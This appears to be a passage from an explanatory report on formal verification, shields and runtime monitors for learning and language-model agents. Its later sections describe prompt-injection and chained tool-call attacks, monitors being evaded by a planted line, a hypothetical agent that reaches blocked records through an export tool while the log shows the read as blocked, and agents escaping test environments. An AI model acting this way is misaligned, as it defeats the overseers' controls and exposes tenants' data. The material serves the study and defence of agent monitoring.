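In their example, chance sends an agent left or right with equal probability. On each side the agent can choose a safe action or a disastrous one, and the probability of disaster may be at most 50%. A controller that chooses the disastrous action on only one side, whichever it is, is acceptable, but one that chooses it on both sides always causes disaster. When an agent on the left proposes the disastrous action, the shield cannot observe what the agent would have done on the right. A shield that allows the action on both sides lets the unacceptable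 controller exceed the limit, while a shield that blocks it on either side interferes with an acceptable controller.

Heck and colleagues therefore keep the safety guarantee and weaken the other one. They call a safe shield "saturated" if it cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. At the fork, one saturated shield allows disaster only on the left and another only on the right. To approach such a shield, they build it up from a log of an agent's behaviour:

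1. Start with a shield that allows only the actions with the lowest achievable risk.
2. Take one entry from the log, consisting of a history and the action that the agent proposed after it, and add it to what the shield allows.
3. Calculate the highest risk that any controller could now reach behind the shield.
4. Keep the entry if this risk is within the limit, discard it otherwise, and go on to the next.

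The shield is safe at each step, though the result depends on the order of the entries. An online version needs no log in advance, because it collects entries during each episode and updates the shield before the next one. Updating in the middle of an episode would break the guarantee. At the fork, each run would add the disaster on whichever side it took, and the agent would fail every time.

The researchers tested the shields on a slippery corridor, a battery-powered device and two drone delivery tasks. These are the results for agents that ignored safety, with a limit of 20%. Each cell gives the chance of a violation, followed by the share of proposed actions that the shield allowed:

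| Task | No shield | Worst-case shield | Earlier type, additive version | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Battery | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 9.7%, 91% |
| Smaller drone task | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Larger drone task | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 20.0%, 74% |

The additive version uses the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio. It broke the limit in two of the four tasks because it allowed every action. In the larger drone task it stayed within the limit and allowed more actions than the new shield, but nothing guaranteed this beforehand.

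In most cases, the new shields came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps. They then answered at least 700 queries per second. However, the guarantee requires the exact transition probabilities, which in practice usually have to be estimated.

### Shields from learned dynamics

Jansen and colleagues estimated parts of their MDP from observations. Reed and Lahijanian point out that the guarantee then holds for the estimated model, but not necessarily for the real system. Their own method carries the uncertainty through to the final result by using an interval MDP, which gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value.

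Their system's next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus random noise. The method has four steps:

1. Fit the function to data with deep kernel learning, which combines a neural network with a statistical method called Gaussian process regression. It gives an error bound with each prediction.
2. Divide the state space into cells. For each action, calculate the lowest and highest probability of moving from any point in one cell to another cell, allowing for the noise and the prediction error.
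3. Combine the interval MDP with the automaton for the formula, and assume the worst probabilities within the intervals.
4. Remove every action after which the risk of a violation could reach a chosen limit, recalculate, and repeat until nothing changes.

For the tank, suppose the data show only that the chance of a 2-litre rise is between 5% and 15%. In the worst case, 15%, opening the valve at 94 litres has a risk of 0.15³, or about 0.34%.

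Reed and Lahijanian prove that from every starting state the algorithm marks as safe, the real system violates the formula with a probability below the limit, which was 5% in their experiments. There is no separate confidence level, because the intervals already include the chance that the error bound fails. The theorem does have conditions:

- The data are independent samples from the system.
- The noise has a known distribution and a known maximum.
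- The unknown function is smooth in a precise sense, with a known limit on how complicated it is.
- The controller takes the same action everywhere within a cell.

The third condition is the hardest to check, because no finite set of samples determines a function's values between them. An engineer has to justify it from knowledge of the system.

The largest test used a realistic simulator of an Earth-observing satellite, with six variables, 51,450 cells and 125,000 data points for each mode of operation. Building the interval MDP took 17 hours. The algorithm found no safe action for the formula "always remain safe", so Reed and Lahijanian instead used "remain safe for the next two steps", where a step lasts one minute. The shield could guarantee this in 59.6% of the cells.

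They then simulated 1,000 satellites that chose actions at random for ten orbits. All of them failed without the shield and survived with it. This is good evidence for that simulator and controller, but it comes from testing, because the theorem covers only two minutes at a time. Ten low orbits take about 15 hours, or 450 two-minute periods. If each period carried an independent 5% risk, a satellite would have about a one in ten billion chance of surviving them all.

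### RECREG

RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli's shielding method, aims to limit the chance of violating the formula over the whole run. It trains a task policy to earn rewards and a separate backup policy to avoid violations. Before the task policy takes each action, the shield estimates the chance of ever violating the formula if the backup policy took over right after that action. If this chance is below the budget for that step, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

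According to the main theorem, the whole run violates the formula with probability at most ε if the budgets add up to at most ε and the backup policy's own risk from the start is below ε. The proof adds up the budgets, so it works for any task policy. But this sum omits any risk the backup policy takes before the task policy's first accepted action. For example, the total risk can exceed a 1% limit if the backup policy has an unavoidable 0.9% risk at the first step and later task actions use most of a 1% budget. The total always stays below 2ε, and it is at most ε if the backup policy has no risk of its own, as in the tank.

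How much the theorem is worth in practice depends on how the shield obtains its estimates:

| Mode | What it needs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The true transition probabilities | The limit holds from the first step of training. |
| Model-based | Enough visits to every state and action | The limit holds with a stated confidence after those visits. |
| Model-free | Endless visits to every state and action | The limit holds once learning has converged, at no stated time. |
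| Deep learning | A neural network that predicts risks accurately | The limit depends on the accuracy of the predictions. |

The two middle modes also assume a known horizon H, such that any action with too much long-run risk already shows it within H steps. For the model-based mode, the required number of visits to each pair of state and action grows in proportion to

```
(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A|·|S|/δ)
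```

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε′ is the permitted error in the estimated risk, and δ is the chance that the estimates are wrong. For the tank, take 100 bands, two commands, a horizon of 3, an error of 0.001 and a δ of 0.001. Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives about 11 billion visits to every combination of band and command. At one visit per second, a single combination would take about 350 years. Some of these combinations, such as opening the valve of a nearly full tank, are ones that the shield is supposed to prevent. The engineer would need a simulator to collect the data, and the guarantee would then apply to the simulator.

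The confidence must also hold for the whole run. The theorem subtracts a failure chance of 2δ for every step, so with a δ of 0.001 it guarantees nothing after 500 steps. Longer runs need a smaller δ, which requires more visits.

In a small version of Pacman with a target of 99% safe episodes, the exact mode reached 99.7% with an average return of 0.995. The model-based mode reached 98.4%, but its average return was only 0.063. The model-free mode had an average return of 0.912, but only 89.4% of its episodes were safe. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute such shortfalls to the difficulty of estimation and exploration in larger state spaces. In most of the other small environments, both learned modes met their targets or came close.

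The deep-learning version uses DreamerV3, a system that learns to predict how an environment develops. Before each action, it simulates 512 possible futures of 30 or 50 steps and blocks the action if the estimated risk exceeds 1%. This threshold bounds the risk only if the predictions are calibrated, meaning that events predicted with a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. Even perfect calibration would not limit the risk of a whole run, because the threshold stayed at 1% for every step. Over a 27,000-step episode of the Atari game Seaquest, the thresholds add up to 270, but a bound on a probability is useful only if it is below 1.

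The experiments still showed fewer violations than DreamerV3 alone. When the submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, violations fell from 17.9 to 2.5 per 10,000 steps, and the average score rose slightly. For a second specification, which good play would mostly satisfy anyway, violations fell only from 5.3 to 4.4.

### Why most LTL objectives cannot be learned with a guarantee

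All these guarantees from data need some extra assumption about the environment. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that this is unavoidable for most formulas, because no algorithm can be "probably approximately correct" for them. Such an algorithm would have to find, in every MDP, a policy that is almost as likely to satisfy the formula as the best one. The number of samples it needs would have to depend only on the desired accuracy, the desired confidence and the numbers of states and actions.

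They show that no algorithm can if the formula depends on an unlimited number of steps. To see why, imagine an agent with two buttons. Each press of the first button has a small probability p of leading to a goal, and each press of the second has the same probability of leading to a trap. Otherwise nothing happens. For the formula "eventually reach the goal", the best policy is to keep pressing the first button, which succeeds with probability 1. Repeatedly pressing the second button leads to the trap with probability 1.

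Until the agent has seen one of these rare events, it can only guess between the buttons. In N presses, the chance of seeing one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a million presses and a p of one in a billion, that is about 0.1%. For any number of presses, there is a p so small that the agent will almost certainly see nothing. To choose correctly with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

```
N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)
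```

samples. For a confidence of 95%, this is about 2.3/p, which has no upper limit if p is unknown. The formula "never fall into the trap" has the same problem, so the result covers safety as well as liveness.

The exceptions are formulas whose truth is always decided within the first H steps, for some fixed H. Yang and colleagues call them finitary. If only the first 1,000 steps count and p is one in a billion, the wrong button leads to the trap with a chance of at most one in a million, so a wrong guess hardly matters. If p is large enough to matter within 1,000 steps, a reasonable number of samples will reveal it. G(level < 100) is not finitary, but "the level stays below 100 for the first 1,000 seconds" is. A deadline inside a formula does not make it finitary if the requirement still applies forever, as in "whenever the level drops below 20, the valve opens within ten seconds."

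Outside this class, the engineer must either know more about the environment or accept a weaker guarantee. If the engineer knows that no possible transition has a probability below 0.001, the minimum for the two buttons is only about 2,300 samples. An algorithm can also report the best accuracy it has reached, though in the worst case this gives no information about the policy. A worst-case shield avoids the problem because its engineer supplies a list of possible transitions instead of estimating it. If the list shows which button can lead to the trap, the shield blocks that button without any samples.

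*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) presents an algorithm that learns to satisfy LTL formulas. It translates a formula into a special kind of Büchi automaton, runs the automaton alongside the environment, and rewards the agent when the automaton makes progress towards acceptance. In an MDP with finitely many states, learning provably converges to a policy that satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability, and the algorithm calculates this probability during training. For continuous states, the method uses neural networks, and the evidence that it works is experimental.

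Both results are correct because the theorem guarantees convergence but does not limit how long it takes. An agent that presses both buttons forever will eventually see a rare event, and from then on it can choose correctly. Yang and colleagues ran several algorithms of this kind on the two-button problem and found that the number of samples they needed rose steeply as p fell. Since p is unknown in practice, an engineer cannot tell from the length of training whether the policy is already good.

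Hasanbeig and colleagues define a policy as satisfying a formula if the formula holds with any probability above zero under that policy. By that definition, a valve controller that lets the tank overflow in 99% of runs still satisfies "the tank never overflows", so an engineer should ask for the calculated probability that the formula holds.

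## What do temporal logic proofs establish for language model agents?

A language model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, for example to search a database, send an email or run a command. After each call, the model reads the result and chooses the next call. Language models are far beyond what today's network verifiers can handle, so existing proofs concern the agent's calls and the rules that apply to them.

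Suppose the company that maintains the water tank uses such an agent to answer tenants' questions. The agent can search the manual, check a tenant's access code and read a flat's record. Because the records show when people use water, the company forbids the agent from reading any record before the user is authenticated.

### Tool calls as a trace

An agent's trace is the ordered list of its tool calls and their results. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives each action one position in the trace and attaches a tool's result to the call that produced it. The "next" operator therefore refers to the next action, however much time passes before it.

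One call can make several propositions true at once, for example by opening a channel and moving a record through it. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, warn against recording such facts as successive steps, because this stretches every time limit in the formulas without producing an error message.

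The company's rule needs two propositions. "Read" is true when a call reads a record, and "auth" is true when a call checks an access code and the code is correct. With the operators introduced earlier, the rule is:

```
(¬read U auth) ∨ G ¬read
```

The second half covers sessions in which nobody authenticates and the agent reads nothing. A past-time operator makes the rule shorter. O φ ("once φ") is true at step i exactly when φ is true at some step j ≤ i. The rule becomes:

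```
G(read → O auth)
```

The same traces satisfy both formulas, but a monitor can check the second one at every step using only what has already happened. It needs a single bit of memory, m, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 after a successful authentication. The monitor blocks any call that would make "read" true while m is 0. Here is one session:

| Step | Proposed call | m before the call | Decision | Result |
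|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Search the manual for "valve noise" | 0 | allow | two pages |
| 1 | Check a code for flat 12 | 0 | allow | wrong code |
| 2 | Read the record of flat 12 | 0 | block | none |
| 3 | Check a new code for flat 12 | 0 | allow | correct code |
| 4 | Read the record of flat 12 | 1 | allow | record |
| 5 | Read the record of flat 14 | 1 | allow | record |

Step 1 shows why "auth" has to depend on the result. If the labelling function used only the tool's name, m would already be 1 at step 2, and the agent could read the record after entering a wrong code.

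Step 5 satisfies the formula but is probably not what the company wants, since the tenant of flat 12 has no right to the record of flat 14. First-order temporal logic solves this by adding variables for data:

```
∀x. G(read(x) → O auth(x))
```

The monitor now keeps a list of authenticated flats and blocks step 5. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) can also require that the authentication took place within a set period, such as the last ten minutes.

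A short induction proves that the blocking monitor enforces the one-bit rule. A blocked call never runs, so the agent can read a record only while m is 1, and m is 1 only after a successful authentication. The formula therefore holds for every trace of executed calls, whatever the language model outputs. Unlike the tank's shield, this monitor needs no environment model, because blocking a call is enough to prevent the read. The shield needed one because the tenants can drain the tank while the valve is closed.

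### Plans, monitors and permissions

Researchers and companies use the word "verification" for three different methods of keeping agents within rules:

| Method | What a successful proof establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a plan before it runs | The planned calls satisfy the formula. | Whether the agent follows the plan and the tools return the expected results |
| Monitoring and blocking calls | Every executed trace satisfies the formula. | Whether the propositions are correct and every action passes through the monitor |
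| Proving properties of a permission policy | The policy permits no request outside a stated boundary. | Whether a program enforces the policy, and usually the order of requests |

Dantas and colleagues define a plan as a finite sequence of actions, each with the state that precedes it. Checking one plan is easy because it means evaluating the formula on one finite trace. The plan "check the code, then read the record" satisfies the company's rule if the code is correct, but if the code is wrong and the agent reads the record anyway, the actual trace violates the rule.

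A better plan has a branch for each possible result, and a model checker can check every branch. The proof still applies only to that plan. Agents often revise their plans when a tool returns something unexpected, and each revision needs a new check.

A monitor that only raises alarms checks one run at a time. To support a theorem about all runs, a monitor must be able to block calls, and someone must have proved that its program implements the formula.

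### NVIDIA's policy prover

Permission policies are usually the easiest of the three to analyse, because a policy is a short text with a precise meaning. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* is a runtime that places each agent in a sandbox. A program outside the sandbox, called the supervisor, checks the agent's requests to external services against a policy. It can allow an agent to read from a service but not write to it. It also keeps the real passwords and keys, and inserts them into a request only after the checks succeed.

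A separate policy prover analyses the policy itself. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, explains how it helps to review changes in the permissions of long-running agents. The prover translates the policy into logic and uses Z3, a widely used solver that searches for values that make a formula true. The basic question is one of containment, meaning whether every request that the policy permits also lies within the operator's boundary. The solver searches for a request r that is a counterexample:

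```
permitted(r) ∧ ¬within_boundary(r)
```

Suppose the tank company's policy permits its agent to read any address that starts with "/flats/", while the operator's boundary allows only meter readings. The solver might return a request for "/flats/12/contact" as a counterexample. The engineer then narrows the policy and runs the solver again. If no counterexample exists, the result covers every possible request, including ones no agent has ever made.

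According to NVIDIA, the prover either shows that the modelled permissions stay within the boundary or finds a specific action that exceeds it. The check includes access that service providers add, which a reviewer reading only the policy could easily miss.

Other companies use the same approach. Watson cites earlier proofs about access policies at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announces a Z3-based framework for the Common Expression Language, in which engineers write policy conditions. Google is concerned that an AI agent asked to write a policy may fit it to the existing tests, so that the policy fails on other inputs.

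The containment theorem has no temporal operator. It concerns single requests, just as the input-output proofs for neural networks concern single inputs. It can contribute to a temporal proof if each request carries a field that records whether the user has been authenticated. The prover can then show that the policy permits a read only if this field is true. To derive G(read → O auth), an engineer must also prove that the supervisor sets the field only after successful authentication and enforces the policy on every read.

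Policy languages are starting to let rules refer directly to an agent's history. In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (2026) explains that NVIDIA is adopting Cedar partly because comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, so an algorithm can always determine whether one permits something the other does not. Temporal policies were still planned in November 2026. AWS had already released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can depend on an agent's earlier calls (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). Dogwood's policy engine sits outside the model and accepts or rejects each proposed call, as the monitor for the tenants' records does.

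The usefulness of a containment proof depends on its boundary. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. If the same agent writes both the policy and the boundary, it can always get a proof by widening the boundary, so a person has to set or review the boundary.

### From single-call rules to temporal contracts

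Many earlier systems for controlling agents use rules about the current call. In AgentSpec, a well-known example by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, each rule combines a triggering event, conditions on the current situation and an action to take when the conditions hold. For instance, a rule might require the user's confirmation before any deletion.

Such rules are easy to understand, but they are poor at catching harm that builds up over several calls. Reading a customer list or sending an email is often harmless, but emailing the list to a stranger is not. Programmers can add flags that record earlier events, though they then have to write and check new code for each application.

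Temporal logic provides a common notation for these rules. In 2024, a system called Safety Chip used LTL to block unsafe actions by robots that follow language instructions. Xiao and colleagues apply the idea to tool calls in ContrAgent, which uses contracts written in LTL on finite traces. Each contract consists of an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. In a refund system, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee might be that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

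ContrAgent turns each contract into finite automata and advances them with every call. After a partial trace, a formula can be in one of four conditions:

- Every continuation satisfies it.
- Every continuation violates it.
- The trace satisfies it so far, but a continuation could violate it.
- The trace violates it so far, but a continuation could still satisfy it.

ContrAgent blocks a call only when every continuation would violate the assumption or the guarantee. Under the rule G(complaint → F reply), for example, a trace with an unanswered complaint does not satisfy the formula, but a later reply can still repair it. ContrAgent therefore blocks nothing and reports a failure only if the session ends without a reply, which it cannot force because it can only refuse calls.

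ContrAgent also handles assumptions differently from the tank's shield, which allows every action once the environment deviates from its model. ContrAgent blocks the event that would make an assumption permanently false and records that the environment, rather than the agent, was at fault.

Xiao and colleagues prove that checking a contract against the recorded trace afterwards finds a violation exactly when checking it step by step would have found one, provided that the contract's guarantee is a safety property and the complete trace satisfies its assumption. This theorem is about the checker and does not show that a proposition such as "the refund is authorised" is true when the checker treats it as true.

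The rest of the evidence is experimental. On four benchmarks, ContrAgent performed comparably to language model judges, trained classifiers and other guardrails, and its checks during a run were orders of magnitude faster. It also always returns the same verdict for the same trace, while a language model judge may not.

### What the AgentDojo and STAC recordings show

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how many attacks a few general temporal rules would detect in recorded runs from existing benchmarks. One benchmark, AgentDojo, covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Another, STAC, contains 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads to a harmful one. Its creators reported that such attacks succeed more than 90% of the time.

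The researchers wrote five rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data outside, or changing a device's settings. A program sorted the recorded tool calls into these types by keywords in the tools' names. MonPoly, an existing monitor for MFOTL, checked the STAC recordings, and the researchers' own monitor checked both sets of recordings.

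| | AgentDojo, runs with GPT-4o | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 1,931 successful attacks | 483 attack chains |
| Attacks flagged | 1,354 (70.1%) | 347 (71.8%) |
| Harmless runs flagged | 36 of 123 (29.3%) | no harmless runs |

With so few harmless runs, the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be between 22% and 38%. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues consider this too high for automatic blocking and suggest using the rules to select runs for human review. Results also varied between tasks. In banking, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because legitimate banking tasks involve payments too. In travel, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

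The false alarms occur mainly because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals. "Once approved" is therefore false at every step, and each rule flags all actions of one type. A list of keywords would have given the same results. A temporal rule can distinguish an approved payment from an unapproved one only if the trace records approvals.

The opposite error occurs in one recording from STAC, where every chain is an attack. The agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then calls `delete`. The keyword program labels the third call as an approval, so the labelled trace satisfies the formula. But the agent made that call itself, and no person approved the deletion.

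MonPoly, the researchers' own monitor, the independently developed DejaVu and the formally verified VeriMon all flagged the same 347 chains. The monitors worked correctly but missed the remaining 136 because of the rules and the labels, so a better monitor would not have caught them.

The monitors also have to react in time. In AgentDojo, a rule fired before the last harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks and only at that call in 17.7%. A monitor that blocks calls could have intervened in both cases, but a recording cannot show what the agent would have tried next.

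Rules that use more of the data distinguish attacks from normal use better, but they give attackers a new target. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules that check where data, such as a payment's recipient, came from. One line planted in the trace defeated a simple version in 94 to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the data to the specific lookup that produced it stopped this attack without missing more attacks or flagging more harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues also propose a recording format with twelve fields, so that future benchmarks contain the history needed to check temporal rules.

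### The 2026 review and the verifier tax

Most of the evidence in this field comes from small studies. Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 for research on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language model agents. They screened 71 papers and included 38, rating the risk of bias as low in six, moderate in 14 and high in 12. The other six made no claims that an experiment could test.

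They then graded the certainty of nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine. Seven received the lowest grade, "very low", meaning further studies are likely to produce substantially different numbers. Each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. The review describes runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce rules. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65%, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences.

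The review is limited because a single reviewer selected the studies, although three authors later screened a repeated search and largely agreed with one another. The methods were fixed in advance but not registered publicly.

One of its most striking findings concerns what happens after a monitor blocks a call. The review uses a measure called the safe success rate:

```
safe success rate = tasks completed correctly and without a violation / all tasks
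```

In a study on τ-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, monitoring blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely is called the verifier tax.

The two percentages are compatible because one is a share of actions and the other is a share of tasks. Suppose an agent proposes ten unsafe actions per task, and each has an independent 6% chance of getting past the monitor. Then at least one gets through in 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%, of tasks. In many of the remaining tasks, the agent may give up or reach a wrong result.

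When the monitor blocks the tenants' agent from reading a record, the agent could ask the tenant for an access code and then complete the task safely. It could apologise and stop, which is safe but leaves the task undone. Or it could call an export tool that returns all the records at once. If the rule does not count an export as a read, the monitor allows the call, and the log still lists the original attempt as blocked.

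The evidence for the verifier tax currently comes from that one study, and Dantas and colleagues call for independent replication. The 5% figure alone does not measure how much monitoring lowers an agent's safe success rate, because an agent that makes many mistakes without a monitor has a low rate anyway. The effect of monitoring is the difference between the agent's rates with and without a monitor.

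Other tasks may give quite different results. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues tested a monitor on simulated missions, including casualty evacuation. A planner with no information about the rules reached a forbidden state in most missions without the monitor and in none with it. About four in five of the episodes in which the monitor refused an action still ended in an outcome that obeyed the rules.

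### Propositions about meaning

Whether an agent called the payment tool is a matter of record. Whether a text is confidential depends on its meaning, and a monitor usually has to leave that judgement to another model. Consider the rule:

```
G(send → ¬confidential)
```

If a classifier decides whether "confidential" is true, a blocking monitor guarantees only that the agent sends no text that the classifier labels confidential. As with the tank's camera, even a small error rate per text can add up to a large risk over many texts.

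A temporal logic formula can refer to a classifier's label for a text, but it cannot be used to check whether the label is right. For this reason, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues place rules about the meaning of free text outside the scope of their temporal monitor. A pedestrian-recognition network raises the same problem, but attackers make it worse for text. They can reword a text until the classifier accepts it, so the error rate measured on ordinary texts may be far lower than the rate on texts an attacker has reworded.

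Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues keep such judgements separate. Their system checks where an action takes effect, when it happens and what the texts mean, and then combines the results. In one scenario, an agent requests a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. The form's cargo field still contains the word "cargo", and only the free text mentions ammunition. The system has to combine all three checks to detect the violation, an aircraft carrying ammunition under medical protection.

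The system distinguishes definite verdicts from presumptive ones, so a guess about a text can never produce a definite refusal. Operators can choose to block presumptive violations too. With that setting on, the researchers observed no successful attacks and no false alarms in the simulations. When they used only one or two of the three checks, a substantial share of the attacks succeeded. These results depend on the simulated texts, whereas a proof of the temporal part would hold for all sequences of labels.

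### Channels that the monitor does not cover

The proof for the tenants' records assumes that the agent can read a record only through the record tool. If the agent can also run commands on the company's server, a single command might copy the whole database. The trace would show only a call to the command tool, so "read" would be false at that step and the formula would still hold. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues likewise write that their monitor's assurance fails if there are missing tools or forged evidence.

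Even an agent's developers can be wrong about which channels exist. In the summer of 2026, agents under evaluation got out of their test environments and reached real systems, as Verma recounts in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026).

An engineer can reduce this risk by monitoring at a lower level. OpenShell controls access to files and networks through the kernel, the core of the operating system. These controls stay in place when an agent runs code it has written or starts other programs. *Tether* (2026) presents a policy engine that tracks processes, files and network calls and has machine-checked proofs. At this level, the command that copies the database appears as a program opening a file.

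However, low-level events are harder to connect to the company's rule. Opening a database file may be part of a permitted read, a nightly backup or a theft, and the event doesn't show whether a tenant has entered the right code. *Tether* therefore includes a step that infers the meaning of an action from system events. Enforcing a rule about authenticated tenants then depends on both that inference and the proved policy engine.

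## How much weight can such a proof bear in the case that a system is safe?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and other industries, including car manufacturing and healthcare, have since adopted them. A proof about a shield can be one step in such an argument, but the other steps have to show that the proof's assumptions are true of the actual system.

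### A safety case for the tank

Suppose the tank's owner wants support for this claim: "In this building, the chance that the tank overflows or runs dry during the next year is below 2%." An engineer could argue for it from six premises:

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The owner needs the level to stay between 0 and 100 litres. | A review of the formula and of example traces with the owner |
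| 2. The level rises by at most 2 litres per second with the valve open and falls by at most 1 with it closed. | Flow measurements at different times of day, pipe diameters, the water company's maximum pressure |
| 3. The gauge is accurate to within the error that the shield allows for. | Calibration against measured volumes, repeated every year |
| 4. The program sends only commands that the shield allows, and does so once per second. | Code review, a test of every state and timing tests, or a proof about the compiled program |
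| 5. The valve obeys every command and receives commands from nowhere else. | Inspection of the wiring, valve tests, maintenance records |
| 6. If premises 2 to 5 hold and the tank starts at a safe level, the level stays between 1 and 99 litres. | The proof |

Given the proof, the tank can overflow or run dry only if at least one of premises 2 to 5 fails, so the chance of either is at most the sum of the four premises' chances of failing. Without the proof, the shield might also fail under some sequence of inflows and outflows even though every part worked.

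Suppose the engineer estimates a 1% chance that the flow limits fail within a year, 0.5% for the gauge, 0.1% for the program and 0.3% for the valve. The total chance of a failure is then at most 1.9%, which supports the owner's claim. If there is also a 0.001% chance of an error in the proof, eliminating it would hardly change the total.

A second gauge would help much more. If the shield allows only commands that are safe at both readings, a wrong reading can cause an overflow only when both gauges are wrong. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail within the year is 0.005², or 0.0025%, and the total drops to about 1.4%. If limescale can block both at once, the improvement is smaller.

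### Keeping the case up to date

According to Feakins and colleagues, work on a safety case should begin with the system's design and continue until the operator retires it. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that serves only to get approval. If the owner installs a pump that raises the water pressure, premise 2 needs new measurements, and a software update means checking premise 4 again.

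Feakins and colleagues find that safety cases for the most capable AI models mostly justify the decision to release a finished model, and give too little attention to decisions made during its design. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and tests of the finished engine are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also criticise one AI safety case for offering evidence that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack without an argument connecting that evidence to the claim. A proof can leave the opposite gap, because it supplies an argument but no evidence for its premises.

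### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious plans for such proofs cover much more than water tanks. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that safety-critical AI systems should have a quantitative safety guarantee, which they argue tests cannot provide. For example, testers had evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They hope for progress like that in bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

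Their approach has three parts, each of which can be weak or strong:

| Part | Weak version | Strong version | In the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model: how the AI's actions affect the world | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that provably covers what the laws of physics allow | The flow limits |
| Safety specification: which effects are acceptable | Instructions in English that another AI interprets | A formula for everything humans might want | The LTL formula |
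| Verifier: shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model | Improvised tests | A sound bound on the probability of failure | The safety game |

The guarantee can be a proof of zero risk, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computation.

The strongest kind of guarantee needs no world model because it holds in every possible world. For example, a program can enforce the tank's three-second rule by blocking any valve switch that comes too early, however the water behaves. Preventing an overflow does require a world model, and most of the disagreement about Guaranteed Safe AI concerns goals that require one.

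### Safeguarded AI in 2026

*Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme based on these ideas, run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and ends in late 2027. It originally had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, specialised AI systems that could use the tools, and demonstrations in areas such as energy grids. ARIA hoped the demonstrations would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

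In November 2025 ARIA dropped the specialised AI systems from the plan, because general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the same abilities. The £18 million set aside for these systems went to the tools instead. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme would probably have found no suitable team. Nora Ammann, the new director, wrote in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

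ARIA has also cancelled its second round of funding for physical applications, but first-round projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will run to completion. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, on topics such as containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices. More teams can apply at any time for £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and ARIA reviews applications every quarter, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice *ARIA*.

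ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to problems with modelling. But software is also the easiest area to model accurately, because code follows written rules. The programme will therefore provide less evidence than planned about whether anyone can model physical systems well enough. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

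In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His main example is the Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make the software fail, but the proof did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would still leave a failure rate of about 40%.

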